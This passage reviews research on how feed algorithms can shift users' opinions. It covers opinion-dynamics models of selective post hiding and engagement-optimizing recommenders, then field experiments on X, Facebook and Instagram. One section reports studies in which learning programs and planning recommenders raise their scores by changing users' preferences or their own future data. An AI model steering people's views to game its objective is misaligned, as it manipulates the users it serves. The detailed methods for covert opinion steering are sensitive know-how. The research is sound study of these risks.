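The feed could hide far more than 5% of the posts people would have seen, because the 5% limit counts links instead of posts and the feed gains most by silencing links that carry many posts. Chen and Zaman based the limit on an audit in which 6.2% of sampled Twitter accounts had been shadow banned at least once within a year, but their feed can silence up to 5% of links every day.

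Raising the limit above 10% brought no further benefit. Chen and Zaman suggest that only a few links matter at any time, which the low value of ε could explain. If opinions were spread evenly and links were random, only about 19% of links would connect people within 0.1 of each other. Half of those would pull the reader's opinion down, so a feed meant to raise the average opinion would benefit from hiding only about 9.5% of links. With a higher ε, more links would matter, and a higher limit might help.

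The limit for each link matters more. When the feed could hide at most half of the posts on any link, it had very little effect. A rule guaranteeing every follower a reasonable chance of seeing each post would therefore restrict this feed more than a cap on the average reduction would.

Chen and Zaman repeated the simulation with 15 combinations of ε (from 0.01 to 1) and ω (from 0.001 to 0.01). The feed made progress towards its goal with all of them. Stronger persuasion steadily increased the feed's effect on the average opinion, but the effect on the spread was less regular. In the French network, for example, the feed drove opinions furthest apart with an ε of 0.3. With an ε of 1, nobody ignores anyone, as in the DeGroot model, and people pull one another together too strongly for the feed to separate them as much.

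The value of ω mainly sets how fast opinions change. Multiplying it by some factor has almost the same effect as running the simulation that many times longer. The one-year results would therefore take about three years to reach if ω were 0.001, and less than four months if it were 0.01. Posting frequency has a similar effect. In the full datasets, the French users tweeted about six times as often as the US users, which is probably one reason why the feed moved their opinions further.

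### Why selecting posts can't create new extremes

A feed that only selects among existing posts can't push anyone beyond the most extreme opinions already present, as long as people average what they see. No post expresses an opinion above the current highest, so averaging can't move anyone above it. The same reasoning applies to the lowest opinion.

Chen and Zaman illustrate this with two groups of five people, whose opinions start at 0.35 and 0.65. To raise the average, the feed blocks posts from the lower group to the higher one, and everyone ends up near 0.65, which is as high as blocking posts can move them.

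The limit also applies in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, because people's starting opinions lie within the same range, but stubbornness usually keeps a feed from reaching the limit. In the three-person network from the first section, a feed whose goal is a high average opinion should hide person 1's posts from person 2 and person 2's posts from person 3.

| Model | Long-run opinions of persons 1, 2, 3 | Average without hiding | Average with hiding |
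|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, θ = 0.2 | 0.52, 0.73, 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Nugent and colleagues prove that a controller, such as a feed, can bring everyone to any target between the lowest and highest opinions just by adding links, provided that nobody is connected at first and no gap between neighbouring opinions is too wide. The controller first gathers the people on each side of the target around the person closest to it on that side, then connects the two groups for the right length of time.

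A feed that recommends strangers' posts can draw on every opinion on the platform, and one that generates new posts would not have that limit. Even if someone on the platform holds each possible opinion, the feed may have too few useful posts. In Chen and Zaman's US network, few users had opinions at the high end of the scale. To raise the average opinion, the feed had to hide posts at full strength all year, partly to keep others from pulling those users' opinions down.

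### When stronger recommendations work less well

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, model a feed that can recommend any opinion, whether or not anyone holds it. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the feed wants everyone at 1. Each person updates by

x_i(t+1) = a Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − a) u_i exp(−α(u_i − x_i(t))²)

Here u_i is the opinion that the feed recommends to person i, and 1 − a is the feed weight. The exponential is 1 if the recommendation matches the person's opinion and shrinks towards 0 as the two move apart. With a higher α, a smaller difference is enough for people to reject a recommendation.

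Suppose that α is 4 and the feed always gives everyone the same recommendation. If it recommends 0.5, everyone ends up at 0.5. If it recommends more than about 0.78, the outcome depends on where people start. The equation implies that with a recommendation of 0.9, a group whose members all agree ends up at 0.9 if it starts above about 0.55, and at 0.05 if it starts below. The stronger recommendation can therefore leave people much further from the target than the weaker one.

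This result depends on how the equation treats rejection. When someone rejects a recommendation, the last term becomes nearly 0, and 0 is also the neutral opinion, so their opinion changes as if they had read a neutral post. A moderate supporter who rejects an extreme post therefore becomes less supportive. If people who rejected a recommendation kept their own opinion instead, recommending 0.9 would slowly but eventually bring everyone to 0.9. This model alone is therefore not enough to conclude that extreme posts backfire.

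Recommending something different to each person avoids the problem. With an α of 4, the best recommendation is about 0.35 for someone whose opinion is 0 and 0.68 for someone whose opinion is 0.5. Once a person's opinion reaches 0.875, the feed can recommend the target itself. Grünter and colleagues prove that this policy brings everyone to the target from any starting opinions, and that no other policy gets them closer in the same amount of time.

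The feed needs each person's current opinion, but only a rough value of α. If that value overstates people's sensitivity, the feed takes smaller steps and still reaches the target. If it understates their sensitivity, the recommendations may be too far from people's opinions, and the feed can fail to reach the target.

Estrada and colleagues describe simulations with several liars who have different targets. A liar who can't stray far from their own opinion does better when a stronger rival is also active, because the rival moves people into the weaker liar's range.

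Success is guaranteed partly because the assumptions are generous: nobody is stubborn, suitable posts exist for every step, and recommendations make up half of every opinion update in the simulation of 20 people. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) also studies manipulation through recommendations, using a controller that learns by trial and error.

### A temporary change with a lasting effect

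In the models so far, contact between people brings their opinions closer together. Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*, instead assume that people who agree make one another's opinions stronger. Positive numbers stand for support and negative numbers for opposition, and there is no maximum. In their main simulation, opinions follow

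dx_i/dt = −x_i + (K/N) Σ_j A_ij tanh(3x_j)

where A_ij is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and the sum includes only people whose opinions are within 0.7 of person i's. K is the strength of interaction. Without contact, opinions fade to 0. The tanh function means that contacts with strong opinions have more influence, up to a maximum.

Hata and colleagues simulated 400 people, divided into supporters and opponents, with an average of 20 contacts each and a K of 20. When they reduced all interaction by 20% for a while and then restored it, nearly everyone ended up on the same side and stayed there. Removing 20% of the links for the same period had the same effect.

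Their simplified equations for two camps of equal size explain why:

1. At first, the camps are at about 0.43 and −0.43. They are 0.86 apart, so they ignore each other.
2. With less reinforcement, their opinions weaken to about 0.27 and −0.27. They are now only 0.53 apart and begin to influence each other.
3. A slight imbalance pulls everyone to one side.
4. When normal interaction returns, the united group reinforces itself until its members are at about 1 or −1.

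The final opinions are more than twice as strong as those in either original camp, so the range limit doesn't hold here. A feed could create new extremes by selection alone if agreement strengthened opinions in this way.

To choose which side wins, the feed has to weaken one camp more than the other, because reducing everyone's interaction equally doesn't determine the winner. When Hata and colleagues reduced interaction among supporters by 20% and all other interaction by 10%, the opponents won. Weakening the opponents instead made the supporters win, and both versions also worked on a real Twitter network. The feed would need to know which side many of its users were on, but it could often infer this from their posts.

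None of the tested network changes could turn a one-sided population back into two camps. That required outside influence, such as propaganda.

How easily the population tips depends on how close the camps already are to influencing each other. In the simplified equations, cutting interaction by about 11% is enough. If K were twice as high, the camps would start much further apart, and the feed would have to cut interaction by about 55%. A platform using this method would need to know how close its users were to the tipping point. Otherwise, it could cause a shift by accident.

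### Users who reason about what they see

Chitiva and Hernández (2026) model users who make the best decision they can with the information they have in *Platform-Induced Coordination*. Each user chooses an action, such as how actively to take part in a campaign. Users want to act in line with their own predisposition and the general mood, but also to act like everyone else. Posts give clues about the mood and the people who wrote them.

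The platform knows whether each user has a high or a low predisposition, but not what they will post. It decides who sees whose posts. Total action is highest when it shows the posts of all users with a high predisposition to everyone and the posts of users with a low predisposition to nobody. The reverse gives the lowest total.

For example, suppose there are two users of each type. With the settings in one of Chitiva and Hernández's illustrations, their formula gives an expected total of 12.2 for the first policy and 7.8 for the second. The total is 10.0 if everyone sees every post or if nobody sees anyone else's.

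Between these bounds, the total depends only on how many people read each post. All readers of a post give it the same weight, which grows with the number of readers because a widely read post is a better guide to what others will do. Four users can form 4,096 networks, but these produce only 55 different expected totals.

Who reads the posts still affects how far apart people's actions are. In one example, the platform gives a low-type user's post a single reader. The total is the same whoever reads it, but the variance falls by 6.7% if the reader is a high-type user and rises by 13.7% if the reader is the other low-type user. Separating the types doesn't always maximize the variance. In another example, the variance is 0.43 if users see only posts by their own type and 0.51 if they see only posts by the other type. It is higher in the second case because users of the same type read different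 posts and disagree more among themselves.

The platform can shift the expected total only because users draw no conclusions from how it selects their feeds. A user who sees only enthusiastic posts treats the missing ones as average. If users knew the selection rule, they would allow for what it hides, and the expected total would be the same under every rule. This follows from averaging the model's equation for the best action over all possible users and posts. The platform could still influence the outcome for a particular group of users.

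Chitiva and Hernández argue that their assumption suits large platforms because their users can't observe the algorithm. It would suit a platform less well if the platform published its ranking rules or if many users suspected it of favouring one side.

### What holds across the models

A platform can move a population's opinions in a chosen direction just by selecting which posts people see, whether people average opinions, reinforce one another or reason about what they read. In the last case, users must be unaware of how the platform selects their posts.

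In all four models, the feed also needs information about individuals to steer opinion reliably. Chen and Zaman's feed and the personalized policy of Grünter and colleagues both use everyone's opinion each day. The feeds in the other two models need data on which side users are on. Without such information, a uniform cut in interaction may help either side, and a uniform recommendation may fail. A platform can estimate opinions from posts, but it will have the least information about users who never post.

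The models differ on whether it matters who reads a post. In Chitiva and Hernández's model, a post's effect on the total depends only on how many people read it, because the effects of different posts simply add up. In Chen and Zaman's model, the same post raises one reader's opinion and lowers another's, so it matters who sees it, as it did in the gerrymandering experiment by Stewart and colleagues.

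The models also differ on what happens once the feed returns to normal. The effect lasts in the DeGroot model and in Hata and colleagues' model, but stubbornness undoes it in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In the three-person example, restoring the hidden posts would bring the average back from 0.75 to 0.41.

The size of the effect is the least certain result. Chen and Zaman's simulated users have no stubbornness, and even a little could matter because each post shifts opinion so slightly. If the sampled US users posted as often as the average user in the full dataset, each would see about three posts a day from the accounts they follow. Together, these posts would move the user less than 1% of the way to the opinions of those accounts. Stubbornness that pulled the user 1% of the way back to their starting opinion each day would be at least as strong. The increases of 9% and 12% are therefore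 better treated as examples of what selecting posts could do to very open users than as forecasts for a real platform.

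## Feeds that optimize for engagement

A feed can move opinion even if it wasn't designed to. One that ranks posts only by the clicks they bring can get more clicks by choosing better posts for its users, or by changing the users so that they click more. People with strong opinions may click more often and more predictably than people with mild ones. If they do, and some posts strengthen people's opinions, showing those posts brings extra clicks later.

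### Scoring one post or planning ahead

Suppose a reader's opinion of a law can run from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly for). The feed can show a balanced post, at 0, or a partisan post, at −1 or 1. The reader clicks on a balanced post with a probability of 0.55 and on a partisan post with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × opinion × post. Each post then moves the reader 30% of the way to its position, an unrealistically large step that keeps the example short. If the reader starts at 0 and sees two posts, the feed's main options are:

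| Posts | Expected clicks | Reader's opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, balanced | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 | 0 |
| Balanced, for | 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05 | 0.30 |
| For, balanced | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | 0.21 |
| For, for | 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15 | 0.51 |

A ranker that scores one post at a time shows two balanced posts. A ranker that plans over both posts shows two partisan ones, because it loses 0.05 clicks on the first post and gains 0.10 on the second. Two posts opposing the law would get the same number of clicks.

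A one-step ranker gains nothing by changing the reader's opinion, but it may do so anyway. If the reader's opinion starts at 0.2, a post for the law has a click probability of 0.60, so the ranker places it above a balanced post. Two such posts move the reader's opinion to 0.61.

The incentive to change people can also return in a system that scores only the next step. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes simple tests in which a learning program could improve its score either as intended or by changing the data it would meet later. Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the tests. When the researchers added an outer loop that trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best, the programs often began to change their own data. In a simulated news feed, the loop made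 users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving programs between environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused, fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

A platform may run a similar loop without intending to. If it tries several ranking systems for months and keeps the one with the most active users, it selects for long-term effects even though each system predicts only immediate clicks.

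*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed using a model trained on past interactions to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. In the paper's simulation, a recommender that planned ahead drove users' preferences to a single point, and a one-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences drifted in the opposite direction. On the paper's measure of unwanted shifts, the recommender that planned ahead did 35% worse than the one-step system, which did 40% worse than a system penalized for shifting preferences. These percentages don't carry over to real people because the simulated users followed an assumed rule of preference change.

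Later work has examined other parts of the process:

- **Learning.** Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that treats preferences as fixed while its recommendations change them. It can polarize users if it relies heavily on what has worked so far and rarely tries alternatives.
- **Creators.** In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024), people who make content also adapt to what the system recommends. Maximizing the variety of recommendations in the short term can then reduce the variety of what creators make, while recommending only each user's closest matches can reduce polarization.
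- **Limits.** *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in one step and over a whole period, relative to a baseline policy.

A lasting change in a feed doesn't prove that its users' preferences changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, points out that a temporary campaign gives the recommender new data. If people respond well to posts they had rarely seen, the system may keep showing such posts after the campaign because it has learned about preferences they already had.

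### A reader and a recommender in a closed loop

In the single-reader model by Rossi and colleagues, the feed usually shows articles from the side with the higher click rate. This can make the reader's opinion more extreme even though the feed doesn't plan ahead. The reader's click probability follows the formula above for partisan posts. Every headline affects the reader equally, whether or not they click, so any lasting bias comes from which articles the feed selects.

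Early clicks can decide which side the feed settles on. Either side is possible if the reader's prejudice lies between −0.45 and 0.45, given a weight of 0.2 on the prejudice and 0.1 on the latest article, and with the less successful side shown 5% of the time. A reader with a prejudice of −0.3 ends up with an opinion of about −0.5 if the feed settles on articles against the issue. If it settles on articles for the issue, which is less likely, the same reader ends up at 0.1, on the other side of the midpoint.

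Extreme opinions also raise the recommender's score. With these weights, a neutral reader clicks on 50% of randomly chosen articles and ends up neutral on average. The recommender raises the click rate to about 63.5% and moves the reader 0.30 in one direction or the other. If it showed the less successful side 25% of the time instead of 5%, it would move the reader only 0.17, or 44% less, but would lose 69% of the extra clicks.

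Real users may protect themselves by ignoring some recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes do this on purpose to keep their preferences from drifting. If people naturally return to a baseline opinion, as some psychological theories hold, following fewer recommendations should let them return to it. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader can't ignore a headline and has no contacts.

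### Giving engagement too much weight

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extend this model to a network of people with opinions on several topics. Their feed plans over an unlimited future. For one person and one topic, with opinion x and recommended position u, it maximizes the total over time of

w_E xu − w_P x² − w_D (x − x_eq)² − w_X u²

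The first term of the feed's objective rewards recommendations that match and reinforce the person's opinion, as a stand-in for engagement. The others penalize polarization, strong recommendations, and distance from x_eq, where the opinion would settle without recommendations. In a network, the objective also penalizes recommending different things to people who influence each other.

The condition for stability comes from comparing the reward with the penalties:

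1. For a given opinion, the recommendation with the highest immediate score is u = w_E x/(2w_X).
2. Its engagement reward minus the penalty for its strength is w_E² x²/(4w_X), so doubling the strength of an opinion quadruples its value to the feed.
3. The penalties on polarization and distance outgrow this gain at extreme opinions if

w_P + w_D > w_E²/(4w_X)

Mariano and Frasca prove that if this holds for the largest engagement weight and the smallest penalties in the population, a best policy exists and opinions settle.

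In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, exactly at the limit, w_E = 6, w_X = 1, w_P + w_D = 9 and x_eq = 0. The feed's score is then −(u − 3x)², so it scores highest when its recommendation u is always three times the person's current opinion x. If the person's inner belief is 0 and pulls as strongly as the feed, the opinion changes at the rate u − 2x, which equals x. An opinion of 0.1 grows to 1 in 2.3 units of time and keeps growing because the model has no maximum, though on a real scale it would stop at the extreme.

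Other weights produce different failures. In one example, a best policy exists but lets some opinions grow without limit. In another, policies can get ever closer to the best possible score, but none reaches it. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), by the same two researchers, adds a penalty for recommendations far from a person's current opinion. It also describes failures involving people's inner beliefs, including a case where no constant adjustment to the recommendations can account for those beliefs.

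Breaking the condition doesn't always make opinions unstable. In the one-person example, opinions still settle without any penalty on polarization or distance, as long as w_E is less than twice w_X. The condition is therefore a safe limit for a designer, but breaking it doesn't by itself show that an existing feed drives people to extremes.

In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca design feeds that stay within the limit. They simulate 20 people with opinions on three topics and set the engagement weight to 0.6. With their other settings unchanged, the condition would hold up to about 2.9. The best feed uses everyone's opinions to choose each recommendation. Two simpler designs use only opinions from a person's own group and the groups directly connected to it, and reach the same final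 opinions by different paths.

All three papers assume that the feed has full information about the network and everyone's opinions, and can recommend a post of any strength. They also assume that the platform chooses to penalize polarization. A platform that optimized engagement alone would have no such penalty to balance the reward.

### What major feeds optimize

Companies describe ranking systems that mostly predict immediate reactions. A typical system estimates the probability of each possible action and adds the estimates up:

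score = Σ_k v_k × P(action k)

Here v_k is the value that the platform assigns to an action such as a like or a reply. These values matter because some actions may signal agitation instead of approval. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cites an early reading of Twitter's 2023 formula in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. With those values, a 2% chance of a reply, even an angry one, would have counted for slightly more than a certain like.

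X has since replaced that system. xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, published the new system's code as *x algorithm*. The code describes a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, which xAI adapted from its Grok-1 model. The transformer predicts the probability of various kinds of engagement with each post, and a weighted combination of these probabilities gives the post's final score. xAI removed all the features that engineers had designed by hand. According to nisalrenuja (2026), a developer's guide to the code, xAI first released it on 20 January 2026 and published a major update on 15 May.

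Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from friends, groups and Pages that a user follows. One model selects about 500 of these, and others predict, for example, whether the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen or follow a link, and how long they will stay on the linked site. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a similar process. The Verge Today's *Meta nick clegg ai feed algorithm explanation* lists a slightly longer-range prediction from an earlier version, which estimated how long a user would spend on the next two posts.

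YouTube's *Recommendations* says the aim is "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences" and lists satisfaction surveys among the system's signals. The system can use surveys to penalize videos that people watch but later regret, although satisfied viewers' opinions may still change. *PLUM* (2025) describes how Google adapted pre-trained language models to generate the identifiers of videos a YouTube user might want, for launch to billions of users. AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk reports that YouTube adapted Google's Gemini model for recommendations and used the result as the starting point for smaller, task-specific models.

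Large ranking models could shift opinions more, as a side effect, if they are better at getting clicks. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a recommender that is better at getting clicks also moves opinions further. Large models don't necessarily optimize for longer-term outcomes, since X's transformer still scores posts by their predicted engagement.

Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that YouTube, Meta and others were using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, and that long-term engagement was becoming a more common goal. For an estimate, it is reasonable to treat a major feed as a ranker that optimizes for immediate engagement, whose developers may also select versions that increase long-term use.

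### Whether engagement moves the average

Optimizing for engagement may pull users in different directions, leaving the average opinion unchanged. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a neutral reader is equally likely to move either way. In a large population of separate neutral readers, opinions would therefore spread out while the average stayed near neutral.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* simulates 100,000 connected users who each hold one of two opinions. Each user sees up to 20 posts from friends and adopts an opinion with a probability equal to its share of those posts. When the feed put posts that agreed with the user first, an even split remained stable, but a 20% minority shrank to between 6% and 9%, mostly within the first 200 rounds. Random and chronological feeds left the minority at 20%.

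A feed that applies the same rule to everybody can still favour whichever side is already larger. Members of the majority usually have enough agreeing friends to fill their feeds, so they never see the other side's posts. Members of the minority often don't, so the feed fills the remaining places with the majority's posts. The size of the shift is uncertain because the feed described here sorts by agreement instead of predicted clicks, and its users have no stubbornness.

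Contact between users can have a similar effect. Suppose the feed that recommends three times each person's current opinion serves two people whose opinions are 0.3 and −0.1. If they don't influence each other, their opinions move apart, to 0.82 and −0.27 after one unit of time. If each influences the other as strongly as the feed does, their opinions move to 0.35 and 0.20. The feed pushes both opinions away from zero, but contact brings them together on the side of the opinion that was stronger at the start.

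The shift can also favor one side if that side's posts are more engaging. In the two-post example, if the click probability of posts for the law were 0.01 higher, a planning ranker would choose them for every neutral reader. If it were 0.1 higher, the ranker would choose them even for a reader who started at −0.11, and that reader would end up at 0.46. The advantage could come from better writing, a larger supply of posts or angrier replies, without the ranker having any goal for readers' opinions.

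## Field experiments on feeds

X's feed favoured conservative posts in the summer of 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks and measured how far their opinions moved.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X's users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. About half of participants had to switch feeds, some in each direction, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

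Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of policy attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The index combines policy priorities with views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (how much people prefer their own party to the other) didn't change.

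Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The published P-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal of the 0.12 effect.

The table shows the raw results for each group. The first results column gives the average share of people's priorities that matched Republican ones, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other columns give the percentage of people with each view or behaviour.

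| Feed before and during the experiment | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Follow a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
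| Effect of switching on, in points (95% interval) | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm held roughly the same views as those who had used it all along. This would make sense if the algorithm had most of its effect early and that effect lasted. If opinions had kept moving at the same pace for years, long-term users should have been much further to the right.

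However, people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, were more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and still found an effect only when the algorithm was switched on. They can't rule out differences they didn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control among people who choose a chronological feed.

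### Accounts that users keep following

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow:

1. The algorithm shows people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. It also cuts the share of posts from news organizations from 26.7% to 11.3%.
2. Some users follow the conservative activists they discover this way.
3. Those accounts' posts then appear in the chronological feed too.
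4. Users who switch the algorithm off don't unfollow the accounts, so they continue to see similar posts.

The third step has some direct support. For some participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, regardless of which feed they were using. Posts by conservative accounts made up a larger share of the chronological feed among people who had switched to the algorithm than among those who had never left the chronological feed. The difference was 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), a relative increase of 60%.

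In the models, this means the algorithm changes the influence matrix, W, as well as adding posts with a feed weight of g. Switching the algorithm off returns g to zero but leaves the new links in W. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, opinions would then return only part of the way. An analyst who estimated stubbornness from the speed of their return would get too low a value unless people also went back to following their old accounts.

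The evidence for persistence is indirect, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off. The people who started following new accounts and the people who kept following old ones were different groups. New follows may also be too rare to explain the whole shift in opinion. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 points but anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4 points, although people who already followed one conservative account may have added others.

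Assigning people accounts to follow would test this mechanism more directly. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and Marshall, 2025) describes such an experiment, designed for the 2024 US elections. It encourages Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for five months. Participants are assigned either creators who post mostly about politics or creators who post mostly about other things, and some are also paid to follow the recommendations. The unpaid group is the better guide to a feed's power, since a platform can normally only recommend accounts.

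### Criticism of the X experiment

Independent researchers mostly praised the design but disagreed about how much the result means. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, Judith Möller describes the effects as small. She notes that media often influence which issues people find important but are less likely to change political values or party identification. She also finds it striking that people who had to switch feeds dropped out more often than those who didn't (22.7% versus 20.9%). That difference could be due to chance, and Gauthier and colleagues calculated that selective dropout doesn't explain their results.

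In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi sees the shift as a by-product of ranking for engagement. He thinks the posts that attracted most attention on X at that time happened to be conservative, so the same kind of ranking could push opinion the other way in another country. Posts in the algorithmic feed did have almost five times as many likes, on average, as posts in the chronological feed. But the experiment can't show whether the conservative tilt came only from engagement or also from other choices by X.

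The shift also seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. The sample is too small to compare the parties reliably, but the pattern resembles the earlier five-person example, in which a feed made supporters more enthusiastic without winning the vote.

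Seeing more of the other side's posts doesn't necessarily make users more likely to be persuaded by them. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research which found that X's feed promotes posts at odds with users' values, particularly for left-leaning users. The researchers suggest that this happens because people reply to posts they dislike. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts might therefore see more of them.

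Pixel Envy's *The Political Effects of Twitter's Feed Algorithm* objects that the experiment tested an old algorithm, from 2023. X has since replaced it, so the 0.12 figure can't be used as an estimate for today's feed without new evidence.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

Academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Moving users to a chronological feed made them use the platforms less but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes after three months. In other experiments, removing reshared posts or political advertisements also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

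Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become less polarized when they see less from their own side. The experiment included 23,377 US Facebook users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Facebook ranked all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower, political or not. The share of posts from such sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the other side replaced less than half of the lost content, and posts from politically mixed sources replaced the rest.

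The researchers measured eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity and belief in claims that suited people's own party. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any outcome. Users partly compensated for seeing fewer like-minded posts by engaging with a larger fraction of those they still saw.

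This result provides little evidence about control over the average opinion. Liberals saw fewer liberal posts and conservatives saw fewer conservative ones, so the intervention did not push both groups in the same direction. Most of the outcomes also measured how closely people kept to their own side. If everyone had moved slightly to the right, conservatives would have scored higher and liberals lower, and the two changes would largely have cancelled. Separate estimates for liberals and conservatives would have revealed such a shift, but the researchers found no significant differences there either.

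Meta's involvement is a possible concern because the company provided the data and made the changes to the feeds. Under the terms of the project, Meta couldn't block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. Meta didn't pay these academics, and they registered their analysis plan before they had the data.

### Reranking hostile posts

Other researchers have used browser extensions to change feeds without a platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment of this kind with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

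Users' feeds were unchanged for the first three days. A language model then checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. For the remaining seven days, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and a second added hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

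People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in US polarization. Both effects are barely statistically significant, so the true values could be much smaller. Participants also answered questions in the feed while using X, with similar results. Those answers also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the final survey.

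Adding posts may have been more efficient than moving them. The first experiment moved an average of 85 posts a day for each user, while the second added only 11 and had an effect of about the same size. The two experiments used separate groups and their estimates are imprecise, so this comparison is only suggestive. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their use of X.

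The browser-extension trial by Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last and whether they extend beyond X. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and compared five ranking methods with the platforms' own feeds. Across all five methods, a combined index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (P < 0.05). The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

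Two of the five methods had significant effects on their own. Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones led to a reduction of 0.042 standard deviations, and filling up to 15% of the feed with news from credible and politically varied outlets led to a reduction of 0.044. Support for political violence and empathy with the other party didn't change measurably, and people didn't know more about the news even when the feed showed them more of it.

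The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used these platforms on their phones saw the ordinary feeds there. Changing all their feeds could therefore have a larger effect. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout had distorted the comparison.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Users | Length of change | Change, compared with users' existing feed | Effect (95% interval) |
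|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Algorithmic instead of chronological feed | Policy attitudes 0.12 SD more conservative (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Chronological instead of algorithmic feed | Policy attitudes 0.02 SD more conservative (about −0.03 to 0.06) |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | Seven of eight outcomes within 0.03 SD of zero (effects of 0.12 or more ruled out) |
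| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | Hostile posts far down the feed | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | Hostile posts added | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party (0.17 to 4.79) |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Affective polarization 0.027 SD lower (P < 0.05) |

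(SD stands for standard deviation.)

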